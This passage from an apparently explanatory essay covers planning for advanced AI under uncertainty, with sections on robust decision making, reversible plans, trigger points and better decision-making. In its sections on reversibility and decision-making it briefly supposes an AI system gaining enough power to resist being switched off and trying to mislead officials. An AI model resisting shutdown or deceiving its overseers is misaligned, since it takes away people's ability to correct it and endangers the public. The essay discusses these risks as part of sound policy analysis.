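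The story was fairly accurate about the automation of programming, which it placed in early 2026. The team called its account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the story, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and put a high priority on obtaining chips, but as far as the team could tell, it had done neither. American companies hadn't reached the level of security in the story, and public concern about AI, as measured by one survey, hadn't grown as predicted. In the earlier grading, the American companies were also much closer together than predicted, with the leader zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

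Most of these misses are about what people and governments would do, as *Futurism's Track Record* would lead us to expect. The forecasters also graded themselves, and a measure of pace assumes that reality is following roughly the same path as the story. An important event that the story never mentioned doesn't lower the score. A planner can use *AI 2027* to check whether her plan would survive events like those it describes, but she would be unwise to prepare only for them.

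### Testing plans against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, started with plans and looked for the futures in which they would fail. This approach, later known as robust decision making, reverses the usual order, in which forecasters first ask what will happen and then choose a plan to suit.

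The people involved first agree on what they want, which plans are available and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use computer models to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common. A water plan, for example, might fail whenever rainfall drops and the population grows quickly. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another plan to be a better choice.

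For example, a government might want defences against engineered diseases and expect AI to help at some point. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Plan | Good AI help comes soon | Good AI help comes late | AI help comes soon but has hidden errors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AI | 100 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Build everything now | 60 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Build the slow parts now, then review every two years | 85 | 70 | 60 | 15 |

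A plan's regret in a given future is the best score available there minus the plan's own score. Waiting has no regret if good help comes soon, but a regret of 80 − 20 = 60 if it comes late. The mixed plan isn't the best in any of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 15 points.

The government can then work out what beliefs would justify a different choice. With these scores, waiting beats the mixed plan on average only if the chance of good help coming soon is above 77%, and building everything now beats it only if that chance is below 29%. Two officials who put the chance at 35% and 70% can therefore agree on the mixed plan without settling their disagreement about AI or knowing how a superintelligence would design a vaccine.

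But the method can only test futures that someone has put into the model. Suppose nobody listed a fourth future, in which a new government stops the reviews and leaves the defences half finished and useless. Waiting would score 40 there, building everything now 50, and the mixed plan 0. The mixed plan's largest regret rises to 50, and building everything now has the smallest, at 40. Running thousands of futures doesn't solve this if they all vary the same few assumptions. The method has mostly helped with problems such as water supply and flooding, where analysts have good models of how rivers behave, and nobody has a comparable model of a superintelligence.

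### Keeping a way back

A planner can also protect herself against surprises she can't list by choosing plans she can undo. Suppose a surprise is equally likely to make a plan 50 points better or 50 points worse than she thought. If she can't change course, the average gain is zero. If she can drop the plan when the news is bad, she gains 50 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 25. So keeping the plan reversible is worth up to 25 points to her, even if she has no idea what the surprise will be.

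This is why it can make sense to give a law an expiry date or to leave part of a research budget unassigned. It also fits the strategies that Aldred says Vinding recommends, which are to do more research on which plans are best and to build up resources with many uses. DiGiovanni doubts that existing strategies of this kind escape his argument. Flexible resources do have unforeseen effects. For example, money saved in the hope that a later generation will be wiser could be spent recklessly.

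Reversing a decision also does not always reverse its effects. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, only 13 years after the first warning, but the gas already in the air lasts for decades. With superintelligence, the effects might be permanent. If a system gained enough power to resist being switched off, repealing the laws that had allowed its makers to build it would make no difference. Keeping options open then means taking care before that point, and it works only if nobody else can take the irreversible step first.

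### Agreeing in advance when to act

A trigger point is a measured level at which people have agreed in advance to take a particular action. Britain's Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences relies partly on trigger points. Officials track the sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or delay expensive works such as replacing the Thames Barrier. They don't need to know how high the sea will be in 2100, because it rises slowly enough to give them decades of warning.

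AI gives less warning, and people disagree about the measurements. Suppose a government had agreed to act when AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of four times, so the government would have had to act if it relied on the survey, even though METR's figures were well below its threshold.

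The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He also estimates that a leading company could do without human programmers once AI made them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

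A treaty that took the government three years to negotiate would need a trigger 36 months before that point. On the same assumptions, the speed-up would then have been only about 1.13 times, which is within the range METR reported for its one study. Acting on the first faint sign would often mean acting on noise, but waiting for a clear reading would leave too little time to negotiate. Trigger points therefore suit responses that people can prepare in advance and carry out quickly, such as a legal power to halt a training run, while slow responses have to start before there is any clear signal.

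People can also ignore a trigger that goes off. A company that promised to stop at a certain level of danger will have spent billions of dollars by the time it gets there, and its managers will find reasons to doubt the test. The company is more likely to obey the trigger if an outsider takes the measurement and the consequences are written into law.

### Getting better at deciding

The most general preparation is to improve how people make decisions on any subject. Research on messenger RNA vaccines is a good example of general work that proved useful. Scientists had been developing the technique for decades, mostly for other diseases. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus in January 2020, researchers designed a vaccine within days, though the trials took most of a year. They had needed to expect that some new virus would come, but not to picture that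 particular one.

Governments could likewise train officials to assess technical evidence and make decisions quickly, and find out which forecasting methods still work on unfamiliar subjects. DiGiovanni suggests testing methods in fields that differ in how often someone has discovered a consideration that overturned earlier conclusions. A method that works where such discoveries are common would deserve more trust as a guide to a world with superintelligence than one that works only where they are rare.

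It is hard to tell whether improvements like these will carry over to dangerous AI systems. An official who has practised responding to floods and epidemics may be no better at responding to a machine that is trying to mislead her. Better decision-making also helps people pursue whatever aims they have, including harmful ones. A ministry that learned to judge evidence well and act within hours would be better at protecting its citizens from a dangerous AI system, but it could also use such a system against them more effectively.
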